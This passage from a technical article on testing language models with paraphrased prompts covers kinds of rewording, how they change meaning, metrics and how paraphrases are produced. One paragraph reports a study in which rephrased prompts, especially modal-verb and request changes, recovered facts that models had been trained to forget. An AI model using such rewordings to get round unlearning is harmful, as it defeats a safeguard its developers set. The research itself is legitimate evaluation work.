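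Grammatical rules can prevent some bad rewordings. Kostić and colleagues used software to identify the subject, object and other parts of each sentence, and attempted a change only if the sentence met certain conditions. To make an active sentence passive, for instance, the software had to find a subject and a direct object. The subject could not be "it" and the main verb could not be "have", since "19 pens are had by Maya" is not normal English. This operation turned "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" in the Maslow question into "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?" Other operations moved a question word within its sentence, or switched between "gives Leo 5 pens" and "gives 5 pens to Leo".

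None of these conditions looks for quantifiers, and a perfectly grammatical passive can change the meaning of a sentence that contains two of them. Compare these sentences:

- Everyone here knows two languages.
- Two languages are known by everyone here.

The active sentence most naturally means that each person knows some two languages, possibly a different two from everyone else. The passive suggests that there are two particular languages that everybody knows. Logicians call this a difference of scope, meaning which quantifier applies inside the other. If K(x, ℓ) means that person x knows language ℓ, the two readings are:

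- Individual reading: ∀x ∃ℓ₁ ≠ ℓ₂ [K(x, ℓ₁) ∧ K(x, ℓ₂)]
- Shared reading: ∃ℓ₁ ≠ ℓ₂ ∀x [K(x, ℓ₁) ∧ K(x, ℓ₂)]

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exist". The shared reading implies the individual one, but not vice versa. If Ana knows English and French, and Ben knows Spanish and German, the individual reading is true and the shared reading is false. If a prompt asks whether everyone in the room could hold a conversation in one language, a model can reasonably answer "not necessarily" to the active version and "yes" to the passive.

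Each sentence can have either reading, which makes the fault easy to miss. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) reviews evidence that English speakers generally prefer the reading in which scope follows word order and process it more efficiently. A passive reverses the order of the quantifiers, so it tends to reverse the preferred reading.

Some linguists would deny that the literal meaning has changed. *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity* reports that Kempson and Cormack (1981) held that such a sentence has only one meaning, the weaker one. On that view, the active and the passive both mean only that each person knows two languages, and leave open whether everyone knows the same two. The objection is that in some pairs of readings, neither is weaker. "Few students know many languages" can mean that only a few students are polyglots, or that many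 languages have few speakers among the students. Suppose every student speaks the same ten languages, and each of thirty other languages has a single speaker. Many languages then have few speakers, but it is false that only a few students are polyglots. Testers don't need to settle this dispute. If competent readers usually take the two prompts differently, a difference between the model's answers is weak evidence of a fault.

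A passive sentence can also be harder to read than an active one with the same meaning. Language Log's post *"Unable to understand some basic sentences"?* describes an experiment in which 31 people with at most 11 years of schooling, who worked in jobs such as shelf-stacking and packing, understood 97% of active sentences and 88% of passives correctly. They got 78% right on one type of sentence with a quantifier. A comparison group made up mostly of graduate students made no mistakes. If a model similarly fails the passive version of the pen problem, the flip counts as a real effect of wording, because the facts and the correct answer have not changed, even though some human readers have a similar difficulty.

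### Discourse changes

A discourse change alters how the whole prompt is organized. The typical operations are putting the question first, reordering the facts, splitting or joining sentences, turning a question into a statement or command, and switching between quoted and reported speech. Not all of these belong to the typology's discourse group. For example, Kovatchev and colleagues put changes of order under "other" and count many cases of splitting and joining as syntax.

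Putting the question first is among the safest of these operations, because it tells the reader what to look for without changing the facts. Reordering the facts is safe only if their order carries no information, as with the rules for a timetable. *SCHEDBench* (2026) tested models on scheduling problems with the constraints shuffled and, separately, with the wording changed. The median change in the rate at which a model's schedules broke the constraints was 0.045 after shuffling and 0.031 after rewording. For all but one model, the effect of rewording was not clearly above the noise floor.

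The order of events in a story carries information. One version of the pen problem reads: "Maya gives away 5 pens. She buys 4 packs of 6 pens. How many pens does she have left?" The facts look the same as in the seed, but readers normally assume that a story tells events in the order they happened. The 5 pens may therefore be ones Maya owned before she bought the packs, which makes 24 a reasonable answer. Linguists call this an implicature, a conclusion that readers draw from how something is said and that goes beyond what the words strictly state.

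Joining sentences can also turn an implied causal connection into an explicit one. In "Maya felt tired. She gave away 5 pens", the connection is only implied, whereas in "Maya felt tired, so she gave away 5 pens", it is explicit. The arithmetic is the same, but the change matters if the question is why she gave them away.

Changing direct speech into reported speech often introduces pronoun errors. Kovatchev's guidelines give a faulty example in which Peter says "I'm on my way!" and the paraphrase has him telling Ana "that she is on her way". A subtler error is to make the pronoun ambiguous, as when Maya tells Priya "I have 19 pens" and the paraphrase is "Maya tells Priya that she has 19 pens". The pens could then belong to either of them. Reordering sentences can have the same effect, for example when a sentence that begins with "She" ends up directly after one about somebody else.

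Changes of emphasis are harder to spot. Kovatchev's guidelines pair "John wore his best suit to the dance last night" with "It was John who wore his best suit to the dance last night", and mark this type of change as always preserving sense. But the second sentence also presupposes that somebody wore his best suit, meaning that it treats this as already given. One test for a presupposition is that it survives in a question or a denial. "Was it Maya who gave away 5 pens?" presupposes that somebody did, while "Did Maya give away 5 pens?" leaves that open. If nobody did, a good answer to the first question has to correct the presupposition instead of just saying no.

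Questions can also stand in for statements and commands. Under the guidelines, "Can I make a reservation?" and "I'd like to make a reservation" are paraphrases because English speakers conventionally use such questions to make requests. But Kovatchev treats pairs that rely on a hint as non-paraphrases, such as "I want some fresh air" and "Could you open the window?", even though a speaker might use either one to get the window opened.

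People rely on hints when they write to chatbots, and they seem to be doing so more. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more indirect and fragmentary and less polite. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. A cluster made only of complete, explicit sentences therefore leaves out a growing share of real use. But a prompt like "4 packs of 6, minus 5?" is harder to certify as equivalent, because the checker has to decide what the writer left unsaid.

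An automatic check may not catch a faulty discourse change. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a catalogue of 68 ready-made prompt changes from IBM. One of them uses a language model to reorder or invert how a task is framed while keeping the task and its answer. In the printed example, "What is the capital of France" becomes a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", and a model judge accepted the two as having the same meaning. The example is cut off there, but probably no ending would make "Paris" the right answer.

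### Do register, tone and role belong here?

Robustness studies often also count changes of register (how formal a text is), tone and role as paraphrases, but they classify these changes differently. Tran treats a change of register as paraphrasing, but puts opening phrases that assign a role or express urgency in a separate family called "context". *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) puts politeness, greetings, hedging and hostility in their own family. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, describe a range of tones from polite to toxic as lexical variation. These labels matter because a result reported for "paraphrases" may partly reflect the effects of insults or roles.

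Sometimes nobody plans these changes. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of prompts for using a model as a judge, and human annotators reviewed them for task meaning. The researchers identified the main differences among the rewordings only afterwards. These included role framing, added context and output specification. The paper's subtitle calls the changes "syntactic rephrasing", but specifying a different output changes the task.

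A change can reasonably be classed as a discourse change if it puts the same content in a different voice without adding to it. "Maya's got 4 packs of 6 and gives 5 pens away, how many's she got left?" qualifies because it is a casual version of the pen seed with the same facts and the same question. Placing "You are an accountant" before the seed does not qualify, because it adds an instruction. New facts also count as added content. For *ALRM* (2026), Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues wrote varied commands for a robot arm, and one casual version of "put the lemon and peach in the trash" adds that the fruits are rotten. Tran's model judge often decided that an added role or emotional opening changed the message. Tran calls this reading reasonable, although the check used only six input texts.

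An accountant should still answer 19, so the added role doesn't affect equivalence for this question. A model that changes its answer because of the role has made a mistake, but the tester can't attribute that mistake to sensitivity to wording, because the model may have been responding to the extra instruction. This is a good reason to report such changes separately.

The effects can also differ greatly in size. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two conflicting instructions of equal authority, and presented them as a simple conjunction, as two personas or as a single fused trait. It measured the change in the answers by total variation distance, which compares how often each answer a occurs under two prompts:

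TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The distance is 0 if the two prompts produce the same mix of answers, and 1 if they never produce the same answer. If a model follows one of the two instructions 80% of the time under one prompt and 50% under another, the distance is 0.3. Changing the framing produced distances of 0.244 to 0.339, depending on the model, compared with 0.023 to 0.075 for ordinary rewording. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the ordinary rewordings changed only the phrase that connected the two instructions. Even so, a single score that pooled both kinds of change would mostly reflect the framing.

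Whether a change in tone preserves a prompt's meaning depends on the task. Shimgekar and colleagues tested seven models on science, maths and general knowledge questions, and accuracy fell as the prompts became more toxic. An insult doesn't change the correct answer to such questions, so these errors are failures of robustness. Tone can matter, however, in tests of whether a model refuses a request. The rewordings in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) include softer and harsher keywords. "How do I get into a locked car?" and "How do I break into a locked car?" may describe the same action, but the harsher verb suggests that the car belongs to somebody else. The verb is then part of the semantic intent, so a model that treats the requests differently may be interpreting them correctly.

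### How often people accept each operation

Bhagat and Hovy tested their list of 25 operations with human judges. For nearly every operation, they chose two words or phrases, found five news sentences containing each, and applied the change, which gave ten sentence pairs. Two annotators then marked each pair as a paraphrase or not. An operation's score is the share of pairs accepted, averaged over the two annotators. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

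The examples in the table are the ones that Bhagat and Hovy use to explain the operations, not the sentences they tested.

| Operation | Example | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ellipsis or repetition | "Chris can run fast, too" / "Chris can, too" | 100% |
| Synonym substitution | "Google bought YouTube" / "Google acquired YouTube" | 95% |
| Approximate numbers | "At least 23" soldiers / "About 25" soldiers | 95% |
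| Change of voice | "Pat loves Chris" / "Chris is loved by Pat" | 85% |
| Converse substitution | "Google bought YouTube" / "YouTube was sold to Google" | 75% |
| Pronoun substitution | "because she is smart" / "because Chris is smart" | 70% |
| Antonym substitution | "Pat ate" / "Pat did not starve" | 65% |
| Swapping a device for its user | "The plane took off" / "The pilot took off" | 30% |

These figures are coarse because each operation has only 20 verdicts, from two annotators judging ten pairs, so a single changed verdict moves a score by 5 percentage points. If the 20 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 76% to 99% for synonyms, 64% to 95% for voice, 53% to 89% for converses and 15% to 52% for devices and their users. The data can't reliably rank synonyms, voice and converses, but they do suggest that swapping a device for its user is worse.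 The true uncertainty is greater than these intervals show, because both annotators judged the same ten pairs, and those pairs came from only two words or phrases. A score of 95% for two well-chosen synonyms is weak evidence about synonyms in general, particularly as Bhagat and Hovy had checked by hand that each sentence used the word in the intended sense.

The scores also measure only approximate sameness of meaning. Bhagat and Hovy remark that a change of voice often produces the most strictly meaning-preserving paraphrases, yet their annotators accepted it less often than approximate numbers. For the pen problem, a change of voice should rank higher, because a passive leaves the answer at 19, while "about 5 pens" removes any exact answer.

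Bhagat and Hovy also counted how often each operation occurs in two collections of paraphrases, using 30 sentence pairs from each. Synonyms made up 37% of the changes in one collection and 19% in the other, while changes of voice made up 1% in both. A tester who gathers people's existing rewordings will therefore get very few changes of voice, and will have to ask for them specifically to learn how a model handles them.

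## Telling the three kinds of change apart

Most real paraphrases mix several kinds of change. Kovatchev and colleagues give the example of two news reports about the same court decision. One reads "A federal magistrate in Fort Lauderdale ordered him held without bail", and the other begins "Zuccarini was ordered held without bail Wednesday by a federal judge". The second replaces "magistrate" with "judge", which is a lexical change, and turns the active sentence into a passive one, which is a syntactic change. It also replaces "him" with a name and adds the day. If a model answered a question correctly from one version and wrongly from the other, we couldn't tell from this pair alone which difference was responsible.

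A single operation can be both lexical and syntactic. Turning "Leo bought a pen from Maya" into "Maya sold a pen to Leo" changes the verb and swaps the positions of the buyer and seller. A paraphraser has to make both changes together, because without the swap the sentence becomes "Leo sold a pen to Maya", which makes Leo the seller.

Researchers also draw the boundaries differently. In the robot-arm study ALRM, Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues classify "Can you pick up the lemon and peach…?" as a syntactic change, whereas the typology of Kovatchev and colleagues classifies a switch from command to question as a discourse change.

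### Three ways to label a paraphrase

A tester can mark every change in a paraphrase, label the paraphrase by its main change, or allow only one change per paraphrase. These policies support different conclusions.

Even experts with detailed guidelines disagree fairly often about which changes a pair of sentences contains. Kovatchev and colleagues had expert annotators mark the changes in each pair, recording the type of each change and the exact words involved in both sentences. Three annotators marked changes of meaning, and were told to mark only substantial ones, while two marked harmless changes. To measure agreement, all of them worked on the same 180 pairs, and the researchers scored each person's marks against another's, treating the other's as correct. A score of 1 means full agreement. For harmless changes, the score was 0.86 when two marks only needed the same type and at least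 one word in common, and 0.68 when they had to cover exactly the same words. For changes of meaning, the scores were 0.72 and 0.68.

The 1,901 pairs of non-paraphrases had 3,406 changes marked as altering meaning, or about 1.8 per pair. In the true paraphrases, additions and deletions made up 26% of the marks and word substitutions 25%. Another 18% were stretches of identical text, which the typology includes as a type. Changes of order made up 3.9%, subordination 2.1%, and voice and similar alternations 0.7%.

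Marking every change lets a tester check whether flips are more common in paraphrases that contain, for example, a passive. With enough data, the tester can also control for the other marked changes. But that requires passives both with and without new vocabulary, and a type that makes up 0.7% of the marks won't supply many of either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* marked its reworded prompts on six overlapping dimensions and found none that consistently raised agreement between models. It covered only 50 prompts, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

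Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues labelled each command by its "core change" from the plain version. They labelled their casual command about rotten fruit "semantics", although it also replaces "trash" with "bin". A tester who labels this way can measure how well a model handles casual commands as a group, but can't conclude that the casual tone caused the failures.

The ALRM results are also too coarse to rank the categories. Four large models averaged 92.3% on lexical rewordings and 84.0% on syntactic ones, but each of these categories has only nine commands, graded 0, 1 or 2, so one grade step on one command moves a model's category score by 5.6 percentage points. Syntactic commands were GPT-5's best category, at 100%, when it wrote a program for the robot, but tied for its worst, at 72.2%, when it called tools one at a time.

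Allowing only one change per paraphrase supports the strongest conclusion, because if the meaning stayed the same and the flips exceed the noise floor, that change caused the excess. But such paraphrases are less like what users write, and they can't show whether two changes that are harmless separately cause flips when combined.

### Measuring the distance from the seed

Labels record the kind of change but not its size. The simplest measure of size is word overlap, which is the number of different words that two prompts share, divided by the number of different words in the two prompts combined. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, define lexical deviation as 1 minus this fraction, after ignoring capital letters and reducing each word to its dictionary form, so that "sells" and "sold" count as the same word:

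lexical deviation = 1 − (shared words / all words)

The pen seed contains 21 different words. Its lexical paraphrase keeps 18 of them and adds "store", "packet" and "purchase", so the two texts contain 24 different words between them. The overlap is 18/24, or 0.75, and the lexical deviation is 0.25.

Liu and Soh also define word position deviation, which measures how far the shared words move. The calculation has three steps:

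1. Number the words in each prompt from 0 and divide by the last number, so that the first word is at position 0 and the last at position 1.
2. For each shared word, find the distance between its positions in the two prompts. If the word occurs several times, match each occurrence to the nearest one in the other prompt and average the distances. Do this in both directions and keep the larger average.
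3. Average the results over all the shared words.

In the pen seed, "sells" is word 2 and the last word is number 23, so its position is 2/23, or 0.09. In the discourse paraphrase, it is word 21 and the last word is number 26, so its position is 0.81, a shift of 0.72. Positions in the table are calculated over the whole prompt, as if it were one sentence.

| Version compared with the seed | Shared / all words | Word overlap | Lexical deviation | Word position deviation |
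| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical | 18 / 24 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Syntactic | 20 / 24 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Discourse | 21 / 23 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Faulty ("gives away 5 packs") | 21 / 21 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Liu and Soh designed word position deviation to capture changes of structure, but here it rises far more when whole sentences move than when the grammar inside them changes. The syntactic paraphrase scores only 0.05 on this measure, and its lexical deviation is above zero because the new grammar needs "are", "by" and "who". So a tester can't identify the kind of change from these two numbers alone. They also don't show whether the meaning survived, since the faulty paraphrase scores almost zero on both.

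They are still useful for spotting a misleading label. The rewordings in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* have an average word overlap of 0.38. That is very low for changes labelled "syntactic", which should keep the main content words.

Parse trees allow a more direct measure of syntactic change. A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into smaller parts. The edit distance between two trees is the smallest number of parts that someone would have to insert, delete or relabel to turn one into the other. Testers can leave out the words and compare only the grammatical labels, so that replacing one noun with another doesn't add to the distance. In a simple grammar, "Maya counts pens" consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the verb phrase contains a verb and another noun phrase. The tree for "Pens are counted by Maya" has four more parts (the auxiliary "are",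 a second verb phrase, the preposition "by" and the phrase that "by" introduces), so the distance is 4. But "Maya is counted by pens" has the same tree as the correct passive, so its distance from the original is also 4.

No such standard measure seems to exist for discourse changes. Liu and Soh divide paraphrasing into lexical and structural changes only, and a parse tree normally covers one sentence. A discourse measure would have to compare facts, so someone would first have to decide where each fact begins and ends and which facts in the two prompts correspond. This is manageable when only order is measured. The pen seed gives the pack size, then what Maya does, then the question. The discourse paraphrase reverses this sequence, so all three pairs of sentences have changed order. But that count ignores a switch from question to command or from a formal to a casual voice, and there is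 no obvious unit for adding such changes together. Measuring mixed changes is also an open problem. Wahle lists metrics that handle several types of change at once as future work.

### Can a model make the change a tester requests?

Testers who want one change per paraphrase usually ask a language model for it, but the model often makes a different change. Vahtola, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Instructions on Paraphrase Generation*, gave GPT-4 definitions and examples of the 25 operations on Bhagat and Hovy's list. GPT-4 wrote both sentences in 25 pairs for each operation, and four annotators judged every pair. On average, they accepted 84.7% of the pairs as paraphrases but found the requested operation in only 69.6%. When asked for a converse such as "buy" and "sell", GPT-4 sometimes just made the sentence passive. Adding up to ten more examples to the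 prompt for three of the hardest operations did not consistently improve the results.

In *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to apply ten of the typology's types to sentences and found a similar pattern. It succeeded 82% of the time with changes of order and 78% with word substitutions, but only 38% with subordination. It applied the wrong type in 60% of the failures, returned the sentence unchanged in 21%, and changed the meaning in only 17%.

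A check on meaning would therefore pass many paraphrases that are labeled with the wrong type of change. Testers need to check the type separately, which people can do reasonably consistently if the definitions are concrete. Vahtola and colleagues' annotators agreed more about whether a pair showed the requested operation (a kappa of 0.71) than about whether it was a paraphrase at all (0.53). Newer models are probably better at making the requested change, but for some seeds no model can make it. For example, "Where does Maya live?" has no ordinary passive because it has no direct object.

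### Does the kind of change affect the answers?

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) applied 26 types of change to the instructions for 120 tasks and tested five models. Lexical changes improved performance by a median of 1.26% and syntactic changes by 1.19%, so the two barely differed. The study's larger figures, such as a 6.7% gain for Mixtral 8x7B, are medians of only the paraphrases that did better than the original. A median calculated that way can't be negative, and random variation alone would make it positive.

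Some of the gains also came from added information. One instruction, "Determine how people feel about this text", was changed to ask whether the sentiment was "positive, negative, or neutral". Wahle and colleagues present this as more specific vocabulary, but the new version also lists the possible answers. The type labels are also doubtful. The paraphraser was a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the typology's corpus, and in the study by Meier and colleagues, a model trained the same way made the requested change only 50% of the time.

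*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) controlled the changes more tightly. GPT-4o made one small change to each item, and the researchers discarded versions that differed from the original by more letters than expected. For classification tasks, four annotators checked each version for fluency and for the intended change. Annotators then labelled the new version without seeing the original label, and the researchers dropped items that had become ambiguous. For maths problems and instructions, the researchers did a lighter check themselves.

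The table gives the percentage of items on which a model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, averaged over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

| Change | Working out what a pronoun refers to | School maths problems | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word substitution | 11.6% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| Active to passive | 19.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
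| Casual style | 14.6% | 4.0% | 11.0% |

The passive has its largest effect on pronouns, which makes sense because it changes the order of the two people a pronoun might refer to. But the effect varies between models. GPT-5's rate was 9.5% for the passive, about the same as its 10.0% for word substitutions. On the maths problems, the differences between the types are too small to interpret, because there were only about 100 items per type and a rate of 1% or 2% could easily be noise.

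FLUKE's categories also mix different kinds of change. Its word substitutions include broader terms, idioms and invented words (a bowl with a "crack" becomes a bowl with a "vibble"), and its casual style edits change both vocabulary and grammar. Adding negation had the largest effect on maths problems, 12.8%, but it often changed the correct answer, so it mostly tests whether a model detects that the problem has changed.

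*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 types of paraphrase to see which still gave access to facts that models had been trained to forget. Changes to modal verbs ranked first in all three model families. In one example, a model gave the supposedly forgotten answer a score of 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me the full name" and 0.621 when it began "What is the full name". Skow and colleagues say that the most effective types often changed how the prompt asked for the information. The switch from question to request may therefore matter more than the modal verb that gives the type its name.

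### Comparing the kinds fairly

A difference in accuracy between lexical and syntactic paraphrases can come from the size of the changes instead of their kind. Kostić and colleagues found that lexical changes lowered accuracy on MMLU much more than syntactic ones, but their lexical method also changed more of the text. It rewrote the whole item, including the answer options, while their syntactic method changed only the main clause of a sentence. In the Maslow question, the lexical version replaces 10 of the 27 distinct words and alters all four options, which gives a lexical deviation of 0.54. The syntactic version adds only one new word, "by", and leaves the options unchanged.

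Larger changes also tend to bring more meaning drift. Liu and Soh found that many of the pairs with the highest lexical deviation in a standard corpus of news paraphrases weren't reasonable paraphrases, because their sentences contained different names or numbers. Tran writes that translating a prompt into another language and back causes more drift when the two languages are more distant.

Drift alone can create an apparent difference between kinds. Suppose a model flips on 4% of sound paraphrases, whether lexical or syntactic, and on every paraphrase that has drifted. If 10% of the lexical paraphrases have drifted but only 2% of the syntactic ones, the flip rates are:

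- Lexical: 0.90 × 4% + 10% = 13.6%
- Syntactic: 0.98 × 4% + 2% = 5.9%

The model would seem more than twice as sensitive to words as to grammar, although it is equally sensitive to both. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) may have had a similar problem. It altered students' answers and measured how well a model judge still graded them. Automatic synonym substitution worsened the grading most, while paraphrasing had almost no effect. But after examining two answers that the judge had wrongly rejected, the researchers concluded that a substitution could cause a rejection by changing the meaning or breaking the grammar.

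Length and reading difficulty cause similar problems. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) found that the GSM8K questions models got wrong had more complex syntax on average than the ones they got right, and that models answered some of the failed questions correctly once they were restructured. Syntactic paraphrases that happen to simplify the grammar may therefore raise accuracy and make a model look robust to syntactic change. The reported gains probably overstate this benefit, though, because they count wrong answers that became right but not right answers that restructuring might have made wrong.

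A matched design deals with these problems by making every kind of change to the same seeds, under the same conditions:

1. Choose only seeds that allow all the kinds of change under comparison.
2. Have the same paraphraser change the same sentences for each kind, and leave any answer options untouched.
3. Keep the versions of each seed close in length and reading difficulty.
4. Make a small and a large change of each kind. A lexical deviation of 0.2 and a word position deviation of 0.2 are not equivalent, so the two scales can't be matched directly, but a tester can see whether flips increase with size within each kind.
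5. Have people who don't know the purpose of each version check its meaning. If any version fails, replace it or drop the seed from the whole comparison.
6. Submit each wording several times, and compare the versions of each seed with one another.

A version that combines the lexical and syntactic changes also shows whether they interact. For the pen problem, the combined version could be "Pens are sold by a store in packets of 6. Maya, who purchases 4 packets, gives away 5 pens. How many pens does she have left?" Suppose that, across many seeds, a model's error rate is 5% on the seeds, 8% on the lexical versions, 7% on the syntactic versions and 18% on the combined ones. The lexical change adds 3 percentage points and the syntactic change adds 2, so the combined versions would have an error rate of 10% if the changes didn't interact. The other 8 points come from the combination, and a test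 that allowed only one change per paraphrase would miss them.

Including discourse changes as well means writing eight versions of each seed, one for every combination. The results will also apply only to prompts that can take all three kinds of change, which rules out very short ones such as "What is 24 − 5?"

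## Who writes the paraphrases, and how

A paraphrase may come from an expert, a paid crowd worker, a fixed rule, a translation system or a language model. Each source produces characteristic mistakes, so knowing how a cluster was made gives a tester some idea of what to check.

### Experts and crowd workers

An expert who understands what a test measures can avoid changes that look harmless to others. *AlienBench* (2026) measures the novelty of models' outputs with a prompt about an imagined creature on a planet. Its five hand-written rewordings vary the verb ("imagine", "picture", "envision") and the words for the creature and the planet. They leave out "extraterrestrial", which would make the request for strangeness explicit, and "animal", which would narrow the category. A general-purpose paraphraser might well have used both. But experts are expensive, and five wordings by one person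 share that person's habits.

Crowd workers can supply more wordings. For *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) had them reword part of each of 1,000 reasoning problems. Most of these problems state a claim, add a piece of information and ask whether it makes the claim more or less likely. For each problem, three workers saw the full text and each wrote three rewordings of the added information. The workers were native English speakers with good records on the crowdsourcing site, and earned about $12 an hour. To encourage variety, a display showed them how many words they had kept from the original as they typed.

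The workers had to write "label-preserving" paraphrases, which keep the correct answer, fit the rest of the problem and describe the same situation. This is looser than two-way entailment, so "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". One of the researchers read every paraphrase in context and kept 7,782, or about 86% of those written if every worker wrote all three. On a sample of 100, four people agreed well about which paraphrases were valid (kappa 0.81).

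One rejected paraphrase shows why the reader needs the context. The claim was that it is okay to cancel a job interview, and the added information, "You are too lazy to get out of bed", weakened it. A worker paraphrased this as feeling sick and being unable to get up, which is a good reason to cancel.

Srikanth and colleagues measured consistency as the probability that a model gets two wordings of a problem both right or both wrong, averaged over the problems. If a model answers a share θ of a problem's wordings correctly, this probability is θ² + (1 − θ)², so a share of 80% gives 0.68. RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained on these tasks, was 86% to 92% consistent and 78% to 88% accurate across four sets of problems, after they weighted the results to match the difficulty of the original tests. A much simpler model was 100% consistent on one set but 52% accurate, barely better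 than guessing.

Current models are far stronger, so the comparison between human and automatic paraphrases is now more useful than the scores. Srikanth and colleagues also collected 7,295 valid paraphrases from two automatic paraphrasers. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar, and RoBERTa was less consistent on them in three of the four sets. The researchers conclude that automatic paraphrases alone can't fully characterise robustness. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the automatic paraphrasers saw only the sentence to reword and not the rest of the problem. The human paraphrases were also less similar to the originals in meaning, by an automatic measure, which could explain some of the extra inconsistency.

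### Rules, templates and translation

A template fixes most of the prompt and offers approved alternatives for the rest. With two choices for "shop", three for "buys" and two for the final question, the pen seed yields 12 wordings, and the author only has to approve a few alternatives. But a bad alternative affects every wording that uses it. If "orders" is one of the three verbs, it appears in four of the 12 wordings, and in those Maya may not have received the pens yet.

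Some templates vary the facts too. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) treats both nouns and numbers as slots, which is a good way to generate enough problems to find very rare errors. The resulting problems involve the same task, but they aren't paraphrases of one another.

Paraphrasing rules that ignore meaning can introduce errors. For *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, the model Qwen3 14B wrote nearly all the paraphrases but repeatedly failed on two questions. The researchers paraphrased those two with a rule that swaps capitalised words joined by "and". This is usually safe for names like "Maya and Leo", but it would change the title *Pride and Prejudice* to *Prejudice and Pride*.

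Machine-translating sentences into another language and back produces large numbers of paraphrases with little human effort. One collection, ParaNMT, has more than 50 million pairs, each matching an English sentence with a machine translation of its existing Czech version back into English. In *ParaFusion*, Jayawardena and Yapa (2024) found malformed paraphrases and non-English sentences in this collection.

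Translation can also lose distinctions that the other language doesn't make. Finnish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "she" can come back as "he". That doesn't affect the answer to the pen problem, but it could change the answer to a problem about both Maya and Leo. The tester also has little control over which kind of change translation makes.

### Language models at scale

Language models have made it practical to reword whole benchmarks. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They left the answer options unchanged and tested 34 models.

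On average, 15% to 30% of questions received at least two different answers across the six wordings. Most models also scored lower on a random mixture of wordings than on the original questions. On MMLU, 28 models did worse, 5 scored about the same and 1 improved.

The models' rankings changed little. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, meaning that fewer than about 5% of pairs of models changed places. This is unsurprising because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and most of the order would survive fairly large changes in their scores.

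The lower scores may partly reflect drift, because some of the instructions to GPT-4o mini risked causing it. One was to avoid negations, which is hard to do with a question like "Which of these is not a mammal?" Another was to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, models choose the best continuation of a short text. If the text stops mid-sentence and the paraphraser finishes the sentence, the four continuations may no longer fit.

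Lunardi and colleagues take the models' answers as confirmation that the paraphrases vary the wording while preserving the meaning. The number of distinct answers rose with each paraphrase they added, and it rose in almost the same way when they added the paraphrases in reverse order.

This argument assumes what it is meant to show. The number of distinct answers to a question can't fall when a tester adds another wording, and paraphrases that have drifted will raise it too. Suppose a model is perfectly robust, but each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of drifting enough to change its answer. The share of questions with a single answer then falls with each added paraphrase, as follows:

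| Paraphrases added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with one answer | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% |

The last figure is within the range that Lunardi and colleagues found, and reversing the order would make no difference. They also note that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and fifth paraphrases. This suggests the two were about equally hard, but doesn't show that either meant the same as the original.

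Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrases need further validation and plan manual checks. Until then, their finding about rankings is safer to rely on than their finding about lower scores, because a paraphrase that changes a question's meaning is likely to lower the scores of most capable models by a similar amount.

### Instructions for the paraphraser

More specific instructions help, but they don't guarantee good paraphrases. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote separate instructions for five kinds of change and prohibited other edits. Human raters checked whether 4,452 paraphrases from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. For changes of voice, only about 33% of GPT-4o's paraphrases and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. Requesting several candidates for each sentence helped. In one case, 62% of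 the synonym paraphrases were valid, but 98% of the sentences had at least one valid paraphrase.

Two of the examples in these instructions were doubtful. One changes "slim" to "skinny", which is less flattering. Another changes "my lil guy" to "my companion", although the writer may have meant a small child. A model that imitates such examples will produce more paraphrases that drift from the original meaning.

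The following instructions are meant for a person or a model rewording a prompt with a known answer:

1. Read the whole prompt, including any answer options, and solve it before you start.
2. Copy every number and unit. Do not round, convert or calculate. "4 packs of 6" must not become "24 pens".
3. Copy names, dates, quotations and technical terms exactly. Use a pronoun only if it can refer to just one person or thing.
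4. Keep every condition, exception and limit, including "if", "unless", "only", "at least", "may" and "must".
5. Make sure that "all", "each", "some" and "not" still apply to the same things. If a sentence has two such words, keep them in the same order.
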